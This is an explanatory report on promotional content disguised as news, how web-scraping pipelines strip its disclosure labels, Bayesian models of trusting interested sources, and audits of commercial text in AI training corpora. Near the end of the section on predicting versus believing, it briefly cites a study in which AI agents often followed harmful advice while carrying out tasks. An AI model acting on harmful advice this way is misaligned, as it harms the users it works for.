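# Promotional content disguised as news in web corpora and how language models learn which sources to trust

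## How paid content is made to look like news and how it reaches a model

Companies and other interested parties have long paid to have promotional content presented as news. Examples include press releases on newspaper websites, sponsored features, product reviews that earn the publisher a commission, and pages from sites that produce cheap articles in bulk. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, take in this material along with reporting when they train on enormous collections of web pages, and many also take it in when they search the web to answer a question. Researchers have begun to ask how much promotional text models take in, whether models can tell it from independent work, and whether they treat it as less reliable when they can.

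In 2015, the Las Vegas Review-Journal ran one such article, "America's Smartphone Obsession Extends to Online Banking". Bank of America sponsored it, and Brandpoint, which offers publishers free ready-made articles, produced it. *The effects of disclosure format on native advertising recognition and audience perceptions* (Amazeen and Wojdynski, 2018) used the article in an experiment, and fewer than one in ten of the people who read it with a disclosure label recognised it as advertising. The label often sits outside the text that software keeps when it collects web pages for AI training, so the training text may contain even less evidence of advertising than those readers had.

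### The kinds of disguised promotion

The main forms differ in who pays, who writes and what US rules ask of them.

| Kind | Who pays | Who writes | US disclosure rule | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release | The organisation it is about, often through a fee to a wire service | The organisation or its PR firm | No set label; the general ban on disguised ads covers product promotion | A company statement on the wire's site; on a news site, often an article under that site's masthead |
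| Native advertising | The advertiser | The advertiser, the publisher's advertising studio, or both | A clear and prominent label, unless the ad is obvious | An article in the house style, usually with a small label |
| Paid placement | A company or its agency | The outlet, a freelancer or the agency | As for native advertising | An ordinary article, or a mention in one, sometimes with no label |
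| Affiliate content | The seller, through a commission on sales | The publisher's staff or freelancers | Disclosure of the commission | A review or ranking with shopping links |
| Content farm | Advertisers and buyers of links | Cheap freelancers or software | None for the site as such; the rules above cover any paid item on it | A site that resembles a magazine or local paper |

Advertisers and publishers' specialist teams routinely write sponsored stories together, according to *Scarcity-driven monetization of digital content*. T Brand Studio, the New York Times's in-house advertising studio, produced ExxonMobil's "The Future of Energy", which appeared on the newspaper's website in 2018. It was part of a campaign for which the oil company paid the Times $5 million, according to Boston University's *Native Ads Are Shaping Climate Opinions*. Other paid placements can be harder to trace. The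 trade publication HBW Insight reported proposed settlements between the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, and two firms, the PR company Creaxion and the publisher Inside Publications. The FTC alleged, among other things, that they had passed off paid ads for a mosquito repellent as the opinions of an independent publisher.

In its policy statement on deceptively formatted ads, the FTC (2015) treats an ad as deceptive if its format misleads people about its commercial nature, even when every claim about the product is true. An accompanying staff guide gives 17 examples. FTC staff reason that knowing something is an ad is likely to change how much weight or credibility people give it. Much of the research on language models examines whether they make the same adjustment.

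An article doesn't need an ad label just because a company paid for it. In one of the guide's examples, a running-shoe company pays a fitness magazine for an article on beautiful holiday spots, which needs no label because it doesn't promote the shoes. In another, a kitchen-cabinet company pays for "10 Must-Haves for a Great Kitchen", which does need one because most of the pictures show the company's products. Staff consider "Ad" and "Paid Advertisement" clear enough. They advise against "Promoted" and warn that readers may take "Presented by" or "Sponsored by" to mean that a company funded an article without influencing it. None of the 17 examples concerns a press release or a content farm, so publishers have only the general principle to apply in those cases.

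### How often readers notice

The University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize* describes two experiments on labels by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans. In the first, 242 people read two online stories, one editorial and one a native ad that quoted an executive of a fictitious company. The ad came in 12 versions, with different label wordings placed at the top, middle or bottom of the page. Seventeen people, or 7 percent, recognized the ad as advertising. Readers were seven times more likely to do so when the label contained "advertising" or "sponsored content" than when it used phrases like "brand voice" or "presented by".

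The second experiment tracked participants' eyes, and 17 percent of them recognised the ads. Only 40 percent looked at a label at the top of the page, compared with 90 percent for one in the middle and 60 percent for one at the bottom. This is in tension with the FTC staff's advice to put the label immediately in front of or above the headline.

In early 2017, Amazeen and Wojdynski showed each person in a representative sample of 800 US adults one of 26 versions of a page with the 515-word banking article. The page was designed to look like Vox, the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. Most versions carried a label, which varied in wording, visual prominence and whether the bank's logo stood beside it. The researchers then asked whether there had been any advertising on the page and, if so, where. Of those who saw a labelled version, 9 percent identified the article. The figure was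 3.4 percent for "partner content", 9.8 percent for wording such as "sponsored content" and 12.0 percent for the plainest wording, such as "paid advertisement from" the bank. These figures may be somewhat low, since some people could have taken "advertising" to mean banner ads and not mentioned the article.

The few participants who did notice rated the publisher's credibility at 3.93 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.46 among those who did not. Part of this gap may come from differences in age and education rather than from noticing, because the researchers could not assign people to notice, and younger and better-educated participants did so more often.

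### From web page to training text

Suppose a newspaper publishes a sponsored article with a proper label. Several things happen to the page before a model learns from it.

Before paid content can reach a model, a crawler, a program that downloads pages automatically, has to collect it. Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a small US nonprofit that has gathered billions of pages since 2008. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes an almost entirely automated process that prioritizes domains that many other sites link to. A sponsored article is therefore more likely to be collected if it appears on the site of a widely linked newspaper. Common Crawl deliberately does little curation and leaves that to its users. Some publishers, including the New York Times, now block its crawler from most or all of their pages, which would keep out their reporting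 as well as their sponsored features.

Old advertising also stays online. ExxonMobil's ad "The Future of Energy" was still live in March 2025, according to ExxonKnews' *Study* (2025), an article in a newsletter critical of the oil industry. The ad presented the company's algae biofuel as a coming source of clean energy, but ExxonMobil had announced in 2023 that it was ending its investment in the fuel.

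The next step is text extraction, in which software tries to keep the article and discard the menus, related links and adverts that surround it in the page's HTML. *A Review of the Challenges with Massive Web-mined Corpora* (Perełkiewicz and Poświata, 2024) explains that leftover text of this kind makes models worse.

Readability is a common extractor, and browsers use it to show pages without clutter. An older copy of its source code, in the Chromium browser project's repository, lists name fragments that mark part of a page as unlikely to be content, including "sponsor", "-ad-", "banner" and "header". The program strips these parts by default and separately cuts footers and asides. A more recent Firefox version of the list, available on the code-search site Searchfox, still has "sponsor" and "-ad-".

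These rules exist to remove adverts that sit beside an article, and they can fail when the article is itself the advert. Suppose the publisher puts "Paid post" in an element named "sponsor-label" and the story in one named "article-body". The first name matches the list of unlikely content and the second matches a list of names that count in an element's favour, so the program is liable to delete the notice and keep the advert. Some people make a similar mistake. In another of Wojdynski's experiments, described by the European Journalism Observatory, 14.6 percent of participants mistook the disclosure label for an ordinary display ad.

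Labels can drop out in other ways too:

- **Images.** If the word "Advertisement" is part of a picture, the page may contain no text to extract. Publishers can attach a written description to an image, but one small extractor, Docs.rs' *decruft 0.1.3*, lists any element whose description contains "advert" for removal.
- **Page templates.** A site may put "Partner content" in the header of a whole section. The documentation of Trafilatura, an extractor built to process millions of documents, treats recurring headers and footers as noise, along with ads.
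- **Linked notices.** An "About this content" link leads to a separate page. The crawler may never fetch that page, and if it does, the notice becomes a document of its own with no tie to the article.
- **Design.** FTC staff mention background shading, outlines and borders as cues that publishers combine with labels. None of these survives conversion to plain text.

Reading the code can't show how often this happens in real training data, because that depends on what publishers call their page elements and which extractor a developer picks. A disclosure written into the story's text is much more likely to survive extraction.

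Developers then remove duplicates. About 40 percent of the data in 84 Common Crawl snapshots were exact copies, according to an analysis that Perełkiewicz and Poświata cite. Press releases are an obvious source of copies, though not always exact ones. When Boston University issued a release by Alison Gold about a study of the ExxonMobil ad, a distribution site ran the same opening but put its own name in the dateline and changed "published today" to a date. A program that looks for identical documents would keep both.

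Near-duplicate methods compare the sets of short word sequences in two documents, A and B. A usual measure is the Jaccard similarity, the number of sequences that the documents share divided by the number that occur in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two documents count as near-duplicates when J, the share of their distinct word sequences that appear in both, is at least 0.8. If a local site runs a release of *n* sequences in full and adds *m* new ones, then J = n / (n + m), which falls below 0.8 once *m* is more than a quarter of *n*. Adding roughly 130 words of local material to a 500-word release is therefore enough for both versions to stay in the corpus. RealNews, a corpus of news articles, still contained 13.63 percent near-duplicates by this standard after its builders had deduplicated it, compared with 3.04 percent for C4, a general web corpus. When the program does find a match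 and keeps a single copy, it doesn't favour the copy with a label.

Next, simple quality rules remove pages that are too short, contain placeholder text or consist mostly of bullet points. Some developers add a classifier trained to recognize good text from sources such as Wikipedia and books, or a small statistical model that scores how predictable the wording is. None of the filters in the review tests whether somebody paid for the text. A competent press release is grammatical, properly punctuated and about the right length, so there is little reason to expect these filters to stop it. The label disclosing the payment is more likely to be removed. "Paid post" is a two-word line without a full stop, so a punctuation rule that works line by line could delete it even if the extractor had kept it.

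The remaining text goes into pre-training, where the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Baack points out that there is too much text for people to label or review by hand. A sponsored article that has lost its disclosure notice enters training in the same form as the reporting around it.

### Training and retrieval

A page can also reach a model by retrieval, in which software fetches the page when a user asks a question and places its text in the model's input. Unlike a training article, which is one of a vast number used to adjust the model's internal parameters, a retrieved page is available to inspect when the model answers, often with its title and web address. FTC staff advise advertisers to put a disclosure at the start of both the title and the address when others republish an ad. A disclosure there could still reach the model after the one on the page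 is gone.

Retrieval software also has to turn web pages into text, so it can lose labels in much the same way. A single page can shape an answer if the search returns few others, which helps explain the trade in articles written for AI systems.

### Recognising, noticing and believing less

Three questions about models are easy to confuse: whether a model can recognise commercial text when asked, whether it does so unprompted while summarising a page or recommending a product, and whether it then relies on the text less. Studies of people, and one older study of language models, give reasons to treat these questions separately.

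Readers identify native advertising more often when they are asked directly whether a text is an ad. In *Adolescents' perceptions of the credibility of informational content*, 82 percent of boys and 85 percent of girls who read a text with native advertising identified it as an ad, far above the rates in the news experiments. But 36 percent of boys and 47 percent of girls who read a text with no advertising also called it an ad, so some of the apparent skill was general suspicion. A test of a model has the same weakness unless it includes genuine articles and counts how many the model mislabels as ads.

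A model's ability to recognise promotion when asked is also weak evidence of how it will behave during another task. Reddy, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Extraneous Content in Podcasts*, trained a small language model to flag sentences in podcast descriptions that were ads, promotions or other off-topic material. It reached an F1 score of 0.94, where 1 means no misses and no false alarms, so most such sentences could be identified from their wording alone. The researchers then trained a different model to write descriptions, using the originals as examples. Half of the originals contained such material, compared with 73.2 percent of the new model's descriptions, which often included ads for the wrong sponsors and web addresses that did not exist. When the researchers cleaned both the transcripts and the descriptions first, the share fell to 2.0 percent. These were small models by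 today's standards, and podcast plugs are cruder than a sponsored feature. Still, training on text with recognisable promotion did not teach the model to leave it out.

People may recognise an ad and still believe its claims. In the 2025 ExxonMobil study, Michelle Amazeen and colleagues divided 1,045 US adults into groups. Some saw the ad with a disclosure, some first saw a warning about energy companies' use of native ads, and some got both. A control group saw neither. Boston University reports that people who had seen the ad without the warning agreed with its claims more than those who had seen the warning, and that the control group agreed least, though this was partly because the control group had not heard of the algae project. Amazeen told the University of Cambridge that disclosures helped people recognise the advertising but did not help them see that the material was biased and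 misleading. A model could likewise identify an article as sponsored and still repeat its claims as fact. Researchers can test for this by comparing how far the model accepts the same claim from a paid source and from an independent one.

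## How much a reader should believe an interested source

Nobody can say that a model trusts a paid article too much without some figure for how much trust the article deserves. Probability theory supplies one. A reader starts with some degree of belief in a claim and then receives a message, such as a favourable review. How far the belief should move depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the message is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule turns this into a multiplication, with belief written as odds (the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false):

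new odds = old odds × P(message | claim true) / P(message | claim false)

P stands for probability and the vertical bar for "given that". If the message is equally probable either way, the ratio is 1 and the reader's belief should not change.

### A single favourable article

Suppose a reader gives a new product a 30 percent chance of working, or odds of 0.3 / 0.7, about 0.43. An independent reviewer praises 80 percent of the products that work and, by mistake, 20 percent of those that fail. The likelihood ratio of the reviewer's praise is 80 / 20 = 4, so praise multiplies the odds by 4 to about 1.71, a probability of about 63 percent.

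An article that the manufacturer paid for praises the product whether or not it works. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and a reader who thought the product had a 30 percent chance of working should still think so. The reader can disregard the article without thinking it false, because it would have appeared either way.

Now suppose that the disclosure label has gone, as can happen when software extracts the text of a page. The reader knows only that companies paid for 30 percent of unlabelled articles, and that makers of working and failing products pay equally often. The probability of praise is then:

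- if the product works, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.86
- if the product fails, 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44

The ratio is about 1.95, and praise raises belief only to about 46 percent. Paid articles are a minority, but they remove roughly half of the effect praise would otherwise have, because they are always favourable and independent articles often aren't. As a result, paid work makes up 53 percent of the articles that praise the product. If 10 percent of all articles were paid, praise would raise belief to 56 percent; if 60 percent were paid, it would raise belief only to 37 percent.

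Leaving aside attacks paid for by rivals, an unlabelled article that pans the product must be independent, so the reader's belief in the product should fall to about 10 percent, just as it would if the reader knew who wrote the article. A reader who responded to hidden advertising by trusting every unlabelled article a little less would therefore trust the critical ones too little.

### Five copies of the same article

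Press releases and syndicated features often appear on many sites. If five sites run the same unlabelled article word for word and none of them checks it, the reader has only one article's worth of evidence and should give the claim a 46 percent probability. A reader who mistakes the copies for five independent reports will multiply the odds by 1.95 five times instead of once and reach about 92 percent.

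The philosopher Alvin Goldman worked out when agreement counts as evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, and asks whether a larger following should make the guru more credible. Let X mean that one person believes a hypothesis H, and let Y mean that a second person believes it too. The likelihood ratio for the two beliefs together is:

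P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

The first fraction is the evidence the reader gets from X alone. The second equals 1 and adds nothing if Y copies X at the same rate whether H is true or false, even if that rate is 100, 80 or 40 percent. Goldman calls a person who copies this way a "non-discriminating reflector". A site that runs whatever press releases fit its available space is in the same position.

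Some editors check an article's claims before running it. Suppose the maker offers the article to four more outlets, and each has a 50 percent chance of running it if the product works and a 40 percent chance if it fails. If all four run it, and they decide independently, each reprint multiplies the odds that the product works by 1.25, and belief rises from 46 to 67 percent. Even this rather weak vetting helps, though belief is still far short of 92 percent. If the outlets would run the article for a fee whether or not the product works, belief stays at 46 percent.

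In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady disputes Goldman's general principle. He agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad way to choose between them, but argues that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the examples are unpersuasive. The reprint calculation doesn't need a general principle, only the assumption that these particular sites would have run the article just as readily if the product had failed. That assumption is plausible for automatic syndication but much less so for a newsroom that calls the company's customers.

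Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, report experiments in which many participants double-counted information when several signals shared an origin. An earlier version, Enke and Zimmermann (2013), gives the example of news outlets that draw on the same press agency. A training corpus poses the same difficulty, because near-duplicates of a press release can survive deduplication without being marked as copies.

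### Working out why someone is saying it

So far we have assumed that the reader knows how often each kind of writer praises a failing product, but in practice the reader has to infer this, partly from what the writer stands to gain.

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010), in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for epistemic vigilance, or guarding against misinformation from others. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning she intends to share it. Both can vary with the occasion. In their example, one can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less when she is selling one. A reader might likewise trust a newspaper's reporting on banks, but trust it less in a feature that a bank sponsored. Sperber and colleagues see vigilance as compatible with trust and opposed only to blind trust. They compare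 it to walking down a crowded street, where people move easily among strangers because everyone pays some attention to everyone else.

Vigilance about motives in particular, or motivational vigilance, now has a mathematical form. Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*, built it from an existing theory of how listeners infer what speakers mean. The earlier theory assumed that speakers want to help. Oktar and colleagues let the speaker want something for themselves as well:

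R_joint(a) = λ R_L(a) + (1 − λ) R_S(a)

Here *a* is an action the listener might take, such as buying the product. R_L(a) is the listener's reward from that action, and R_S(a) is the speaker's. The speaker's benevolence, λ, ranges from 0 (caring only about their own reward) to 1 (caring only about the listener's).

The speaker then chooses what to say by considering what it will lead the listener to do:

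P_S(u) ∝ exp[ β × Σ R_joint(a) × π(a | u) ]

Here *u* is an utterance, and π(a | u) is the probability that a naive listener, who takes the speaker at their word, performs action *a* after hearing it. Σ sums the results over all available actions. β measures how consistently the speaker picks the most rewarding utterance. The exponential function, exp, makes every score positive, and ∝ ("proportional to") means the scores are then scaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

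A vigilant listener knows that speakers do this and reasons backwards from the utterance:

P(R_L | u) ∝ P_S(u | R_S, R_L, λ) × P(R_S) × P(R_L) × P(λ)

The left side is what the listener believes about their own reward after hearing *u*. The right side multiplies the probability that a speaker with given motives would have said *u* by the listener's prior beliefs about each party's reward and the speaker's benevolence, then sums over every combination of motives the listener considers possible. The prior on the speaker's reward, P(R_S), accounts for hidden payments. A reader who can't see whether a company paid for an article has to weight both possibilities by how common each is.

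These equations can be applied to the product example. Suppose buying is worth +1 to the reader if the product works and −1 if it fails, and not buying is worth 0 to everyone. A naive reader buys after praise and doesn't buy after criticism. With β set at about 1.39, a wholly benevolent reviewer praises 80 percent of working products and 20 percent of failing ones, as before. The table shows how strongly a vigilant reader who starts with a 30 percent belief that the product works should believe it after praise, for different commissions measured in the same units as the reader's reward.

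| Speaker's benevolence | No commission | Commission of 1 | Commission of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1, wholly benevolent | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| λ = 0.5, mixed motives | 46% | 41% | 34% |
| λ = 0, wholly selfish | 30% | 30% | 30% |

In the middle row, the commission is another possible reason for the praise, so the praise is weaker evidence that the product is good. Statisticians call this "explaining away". The selfish speaker with no commission is no more informative than the one with a large commission, because someone who gains nothing and doesn't care about the reader has no reason to say one thing rather than another.

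The model also predicts people's judgments fairly well. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) reports two experiments with US adults. In one, each of 626 people judged either a credit card, a house or a medical prescription. In the credit card version, the recommendation came from a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner, who stood to receive a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. The other two versions were similar. Across the 16 combinations in each version, people's average judgments correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99. But a much cruder rule, subtracting the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, explained as much of the variation in individual answers, so on that evidence alone, people might just have been trusting anyone with something to gain less.

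### When an interested source deserves belief

Discounting every speaker who has something to gain is also a mistake. In the other experiment, 555 people read versions of the same stories in which the speaker's reward rose with the listener's. For example, the speaker and listener split the credit card bonus equally, and drug companies paid doctors according to their past success in treating patients. In these versions, larger incentives made people trust the advice more. The vigilance model still matched the average judgments, with a correlation of 0.96 in all three stories, while the subtraction rule's correlations were negative. The researchers had excluded 83 people who didn't understand that the rewards rose together, so the result applies to people who understand the payoffs, and many readers of real advertisements don't know what the payoffs are.

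The equations give the same answer for the product. If the seller pays the wholly selfish speaker from the table the commission only when the product works, and charges them the same amount when it fails, the speaker's interests coincide with the reader's. Their praise should then raise belief to 63 percent, as much as a benevolent reviewer's would. An affiliate reviewer who loses the commission when a customer returns the product has interests that partly match the reader's.

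Some paid claims are informative for other reasons, so a reader who discards everything with a commercial origin loses useful information. A press release that gives a product's price or release date is usually right, since the company knows the answer and customers would soon discover a false one. Sperber and colleagues point out more generally that misinforming people one deals with repeatedly can damage one's reputation enough to outweigh the gain. The decision to advertise may also be informative. If 60 percent of companies with working products paid for an article and only 40 percent of those with failing products did, seeing one would raise a reader's belief that the product works from 30 to 39 percent, even if the wording was the same in both cases.

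An interested source deserves particular attention when it reports something against its own interest. Goldman cites research on published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. It is unclear how much of this gap was due to bias, because companies may have sponsored trials of more promising drugs. If bias explains much of it, a reader should give a company-sponsored study less weight than a nonprofit-sponsored one when its conclusion is favourable, but at least as much when it finds against the company's own drug.

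How much to trust a commercial source depends on the claim as well as the source, so a fixed penalty for all commercial sources would be poorly calibrated. A reader should be very skeptical when a sponsored feature calls a mattress "the best mattress of the year," but only slightly skeptical of the dimensions it lists.

### Judging a source one cannot check

These calculations require knowing how often a reviewer is right, what share of articles companies paid for, and how benevolent a speaker is. Most readers have no direct way to find out.

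Philosophers have argued for centuries about what entitles people to believe what they are told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* sets out the two main positions. Reductionists, who trace their view to David Hume, hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think a speaker reliable, and that these reasons can't rest entirely on what other people have said. Non-reductionists, who trace theirs to Thomas Reid, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless there is some reason for doubt.

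A traveller in a new country who asks a stranger the way to the hotel seems justified in believing the answer despite knowing nothing about the stranger, which is hard for reductionists to explain. Non-reductionists have to explain why believing an anonymous blogger looks gullible, even if the reader has no particular reason to doubt the claim. Disguised promotion is closer to the blogger's case, but the disguise also removes the reason for doubt that a reader would otherwise have had.

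Reductionists also face a problem of circularity, which is sharpest when they want grounds for trusting testimony in general. To check Alice's word I may have to rely on Bill, and to check Bill I may have to rely on Carly, whom I can check only through Alice. People can sometimes break out of the circle by looking for themselves, but a language model trained only on text can't do so during that training, because it can check documents only against other documents.

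Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between experts who disagree: their arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Each has a weakness when applied to paid content. A novice may be unable to evaluate the arguments and may mistake polish for expertise. Reprints can look like agreement from other experts. An outlet's reputation is a sort of credential, and paid placement gives advertisers the use of it. Interests are often among the easier things for a novice to discover, but paid content without a disclosure label hides them.

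Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because claims that only an expert can assess today may become easy to check later. Hardly anyone can now work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can check by looking up. Product claims can often be checked later too. If a company promises that a battery will last ten years, its customers will know after ten years whether it did. A reader who remembers who made the promise can then adjust their trust in that company. A training corpus may contain both the promise and the complaints, but to learn from them, a model must connect two documents written years apart and attribute the promise to the company even if it appeared under a newspaper's name.

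### Predicting a text and believing it

Sperber and colleagues distinguish understanding a message from accepting it. A hearer can understand exactly what a salesman wants them to believe without believing it. Pre-training rewards language models for something closer to understanding than to acceptance.

Pre-training penalises a language model according to the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. Suppose a sponsored feature about a mattress contains the words "I have never slept" and the next word is "better". A model that gave "better" a probability of 90 percent receives a penalty of 0.11, and one that gave it 30 percent receives 1.20. The penalties would be the same if the advertiser had invented the speaker. Training on that page therefore improves the model's prediction of how an advertorial continues,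 without rewarding it for doubting what the advertorial claims.

An accurate prediction of what articles say can differ widely from what a reader should believe. Suppose the web contains six articles about the product in the earlier example, of which five are copies of one unlabelled article that praises it and the sixth is an independent article that criticises it. A model asked for the probability that a randomly chosen article is favourable should answer 83 percent. A reader who recognised the copies and weighed the evidence correctly would put the chance that the product works at about 17 percent. If a user asks whether the product is any good and the model continues with whatever people most often write about it, its answer will be based on the 83 percent figure.

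Training on prediction encourages a model to learn the signs of an advertorial, because recognising one helps it predict the next sentence. If the corpus also contains independent writing on the same subject, the model can learn to discount paid praise. After seeing such praise for the product, it should give the next independent review a 38 percent chance of being favourable. If it had treated the paid article as independent, it would put the chance at 58 percent and predict the review less well. This effect is weakest for obscure products, because the company and its agencies may have written nearly everything about them.

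Even a model that learned to distinguish advertorials from news perfectly would not necessarily apply that knowledge when answering a question. It could use the knowledge to write a convincing advertorial or to continue text in the style of one, and this would satisfy the training objective equally well. Something besides that objective has to make the model take a source's motive into account when it answers a user.

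Developers train models further after pre-training, which could supply the connection. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this training prioritizes following instructions and satisfying users, not necessarily watching for incentives. But the paper rejects the stronger claim that such training makes vigilance impossible, because the models it scored against the Oktar model in simple scenarios did show vigilance. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) later found that AI agents rated harmful advice lower than helpful advice when asked to value it, although the same models often followed harmful advice while carrying out a task.

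## How much commercial text is in training corpora

The calculations in the previous section used 30 percent only as an example of the share of unlabelled articles that companies had paid for. Audits of training corpora might one day supply a real figure, but the audits discussed here have mostly measured openly commercial text, such as product pages and company announcements. That text makes up very roughly a tenth to a fifth of two large English web corpora. None of the audits measured the share of articles on news sites that somebody paid for.

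They also cover only corpora that outsiders can inspect. Most leading developers do not disclose how they turn raw web pages into training data, according to *Data, Data Everywhere* (Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2024), a study by NVIDIA researchers.

### Counting by website

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) is an early audit of C4, a general web corpus of 156 billion tokens from 365 million documents, all from a single Common Crawl snapshot of April 2019. The auditors ranked websites by how much text they supplied. A patent site came first, and Wikipedia, the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times were in the top 25. The auditors also estimated how old the pages were and which countries hosted them, but did not sort pages by commercial purpose. They noted that information about a web text's author is often unavailable. C4's developers had applied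 the kind of line-by-line punctuation rule that deletes "Paid post" labels.

Counting by website has since become much easier. *Practical Datasets for Analyzing LLM Corpora Derived from Common Crawl* (Hagar and Bandy, 2025) provides website-level statistics for 96 Common Crawl snapshots, along with the web addresses of the pages in three corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and CulturaX. A researcher could use these to count the pages from press-release wires such as PR Newswire and Business Wire before and after filtering. The other audits in this section give no such count. The count would be a minimum for press releases, because companies also post them on their own sites and news sites reprint them.

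*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) studied, among other things, how websites make money. Annotators visited the sites that supply the most text to C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, and compared them with 2,000 sites drawn at random from those that appear in all three corpora.

| Feature of the site | 2,000 largest sources | Random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Carries advertisements | 53.2% | 5.4% |
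| Has a paywall | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Publishes news | 50.0% | 5.3% |
| Sells goods online | 10.1% | 10.6% |
| Belongs to an organisation or individual | 12.7% | 71.2% |

The largest sources carry more advertising, probably because so many of them are news publishers. But the annotators counted only automatic ads embedded in a site's pages, so a manufacturer's website may count as having no advertisements even if every page promotes the manufacturer. A newspaper with banner ads counts as having advertisements even if it runs no paid articles. Sites of organisations and individuals supply about half the tokens in each corpus, and online shops supply an estimated 18 to 33 percent. The estimates for shops are very uncertain, and for RefinedWeb the margin of error is larger than the estimate.

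### Sorting pages by type

A website count treats all of a site's pages alike, so other researchers have trained classifiers, small models that put each page in a category. Parmar and colleagues trained one on a modest set of labelled pages and ran it on more than 90 Common Crawl snapshots. They found that news articles, blogs and what they called "websites" together made up over 65 percent of documents. The "websites" category covers homepages for organisations, products and individuals, so it includes both a company's sales pitch and a student's personal page.

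Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *WanJuan-CC*, built a filter specifically for advertising. Their Common Crawl data still contained a good deal of promotional content after they had removed malformed, duplicate and unsafe pages. Annotators followed a detailed guide to label pages as advertisements or not, and the researchers used these labels to train a classifier based on BERT, an older and fairly small language model. This classifier and a second one that looked for badly written text together removed about half of the remaining documents. Jin and colleagues report only this combined figure, so readers can't tell from it how much of the text was advertising.

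*Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed breakdown, using a tool called WebOrganizer. A large language model, Llama 3.1 405B, assigned each of about 80,000 pages to one of 24 formats based on its text and web address. A much smaller model learned to imitate these choices and then labelled a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens. The table shows some of the results as shares of tokens.

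| Format | Includes | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu filter | After DCLM-fasttext filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product page | Descriptions and promotion of products and services | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisational news | Press releases, company and university blogs | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Spam and ads | Short ads, text stuffed with search keywords | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Organisational "about" page | Organisations' descriptions of themselves | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
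| *Sum of these four* | | *18.8%* | *8.6%* | *5.1%* |
| News article | Journalists' reports on current events | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| Listicle | "Top 10" lists and similar articles | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| Nonfiction writing | Long reads, profiles, editorials, essays | 6.6% | 13.7% | 11.0% |

Text that organisations write about themselves and their products, together with spam, makes up about twice as much of the corpus as news articles. This is an imprecise measure of commercial text because it includes text from universities and government agencies and leaves out affiliate rankings, which the classifier would probably label as listicles or blogs.

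The last two columns show the mix after a developer keeps only the pages that score highest on a quality filter. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value. DCLM-fasttext scores them for their resemblance to a reference collection, mostly conversations with GPT-4. Both remove a large part of the openly promotional text, but they differ in how many press releases they remove. FineWeb-Edu reduces the share of organisational news by about a quarter, and that of journalism by roughly the same amount. DCLM-fasttext reduces organisational news by more than four fifths and journalism by a little over half. The choice of filter can therefore greatly affect how many press releases a model is trained on.

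Neither filter changes the share of listicles much, and both roughly double the share of nonfiction writing. A polished sponsored feature such as ExxonMobil's "The Future of Energy" might well be classified as nonfiction. If so, these filters could increase the share of the most convincing paid content while removing the crudest, though Wettig and colleagues did not test this.

These percentages also contain classification errors. On pages where the large model was at least 75 percent confident, the small one assigned the same format 91.8 percent of the time, and 80.5 percent for the format with the lowest agreement. These rates measure only agreement between the two language models, so they don't show how often either was right about a page's purpose.

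Linguists have a similar scheme based on registers, which are varieties of text for particular situations, such as instructions, song lyrics or news. One register, informational persuasion, covers advertisements and commercial sites. HPLT v2 is a collection of web text in 193 languages. A classifier assigned 10.8 percent of its English part to informational persuasion and 5.4 percent to opinion, which includes reviews, according to Burchell, de Gibert and colleagues (2025) in *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)*.

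The share varies widely with the corpus. *Beyond the English Web* (2021) lists shares of informational persuasion from 2.75 to 24.15 percent across four collections. It also notes that people who label registers by hand agree relatively little. The range of a tenth to a fifth therefore describes only two corpora and two sets of definitions, and another audit could easily find a figure outside it.

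### How commercial text affects a model's abilities

In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) trained separate models of 1.71 billion parameters, each on up to 100 billion tokens from one register, or type of text, in HPLT v2. They then tested the models on nine benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The three worst models were those trained on informational persuasion, lyrics and machine-translated text. The informational persuasion model did worse than random guessing on ARC Challenge, a set of science exam questions.

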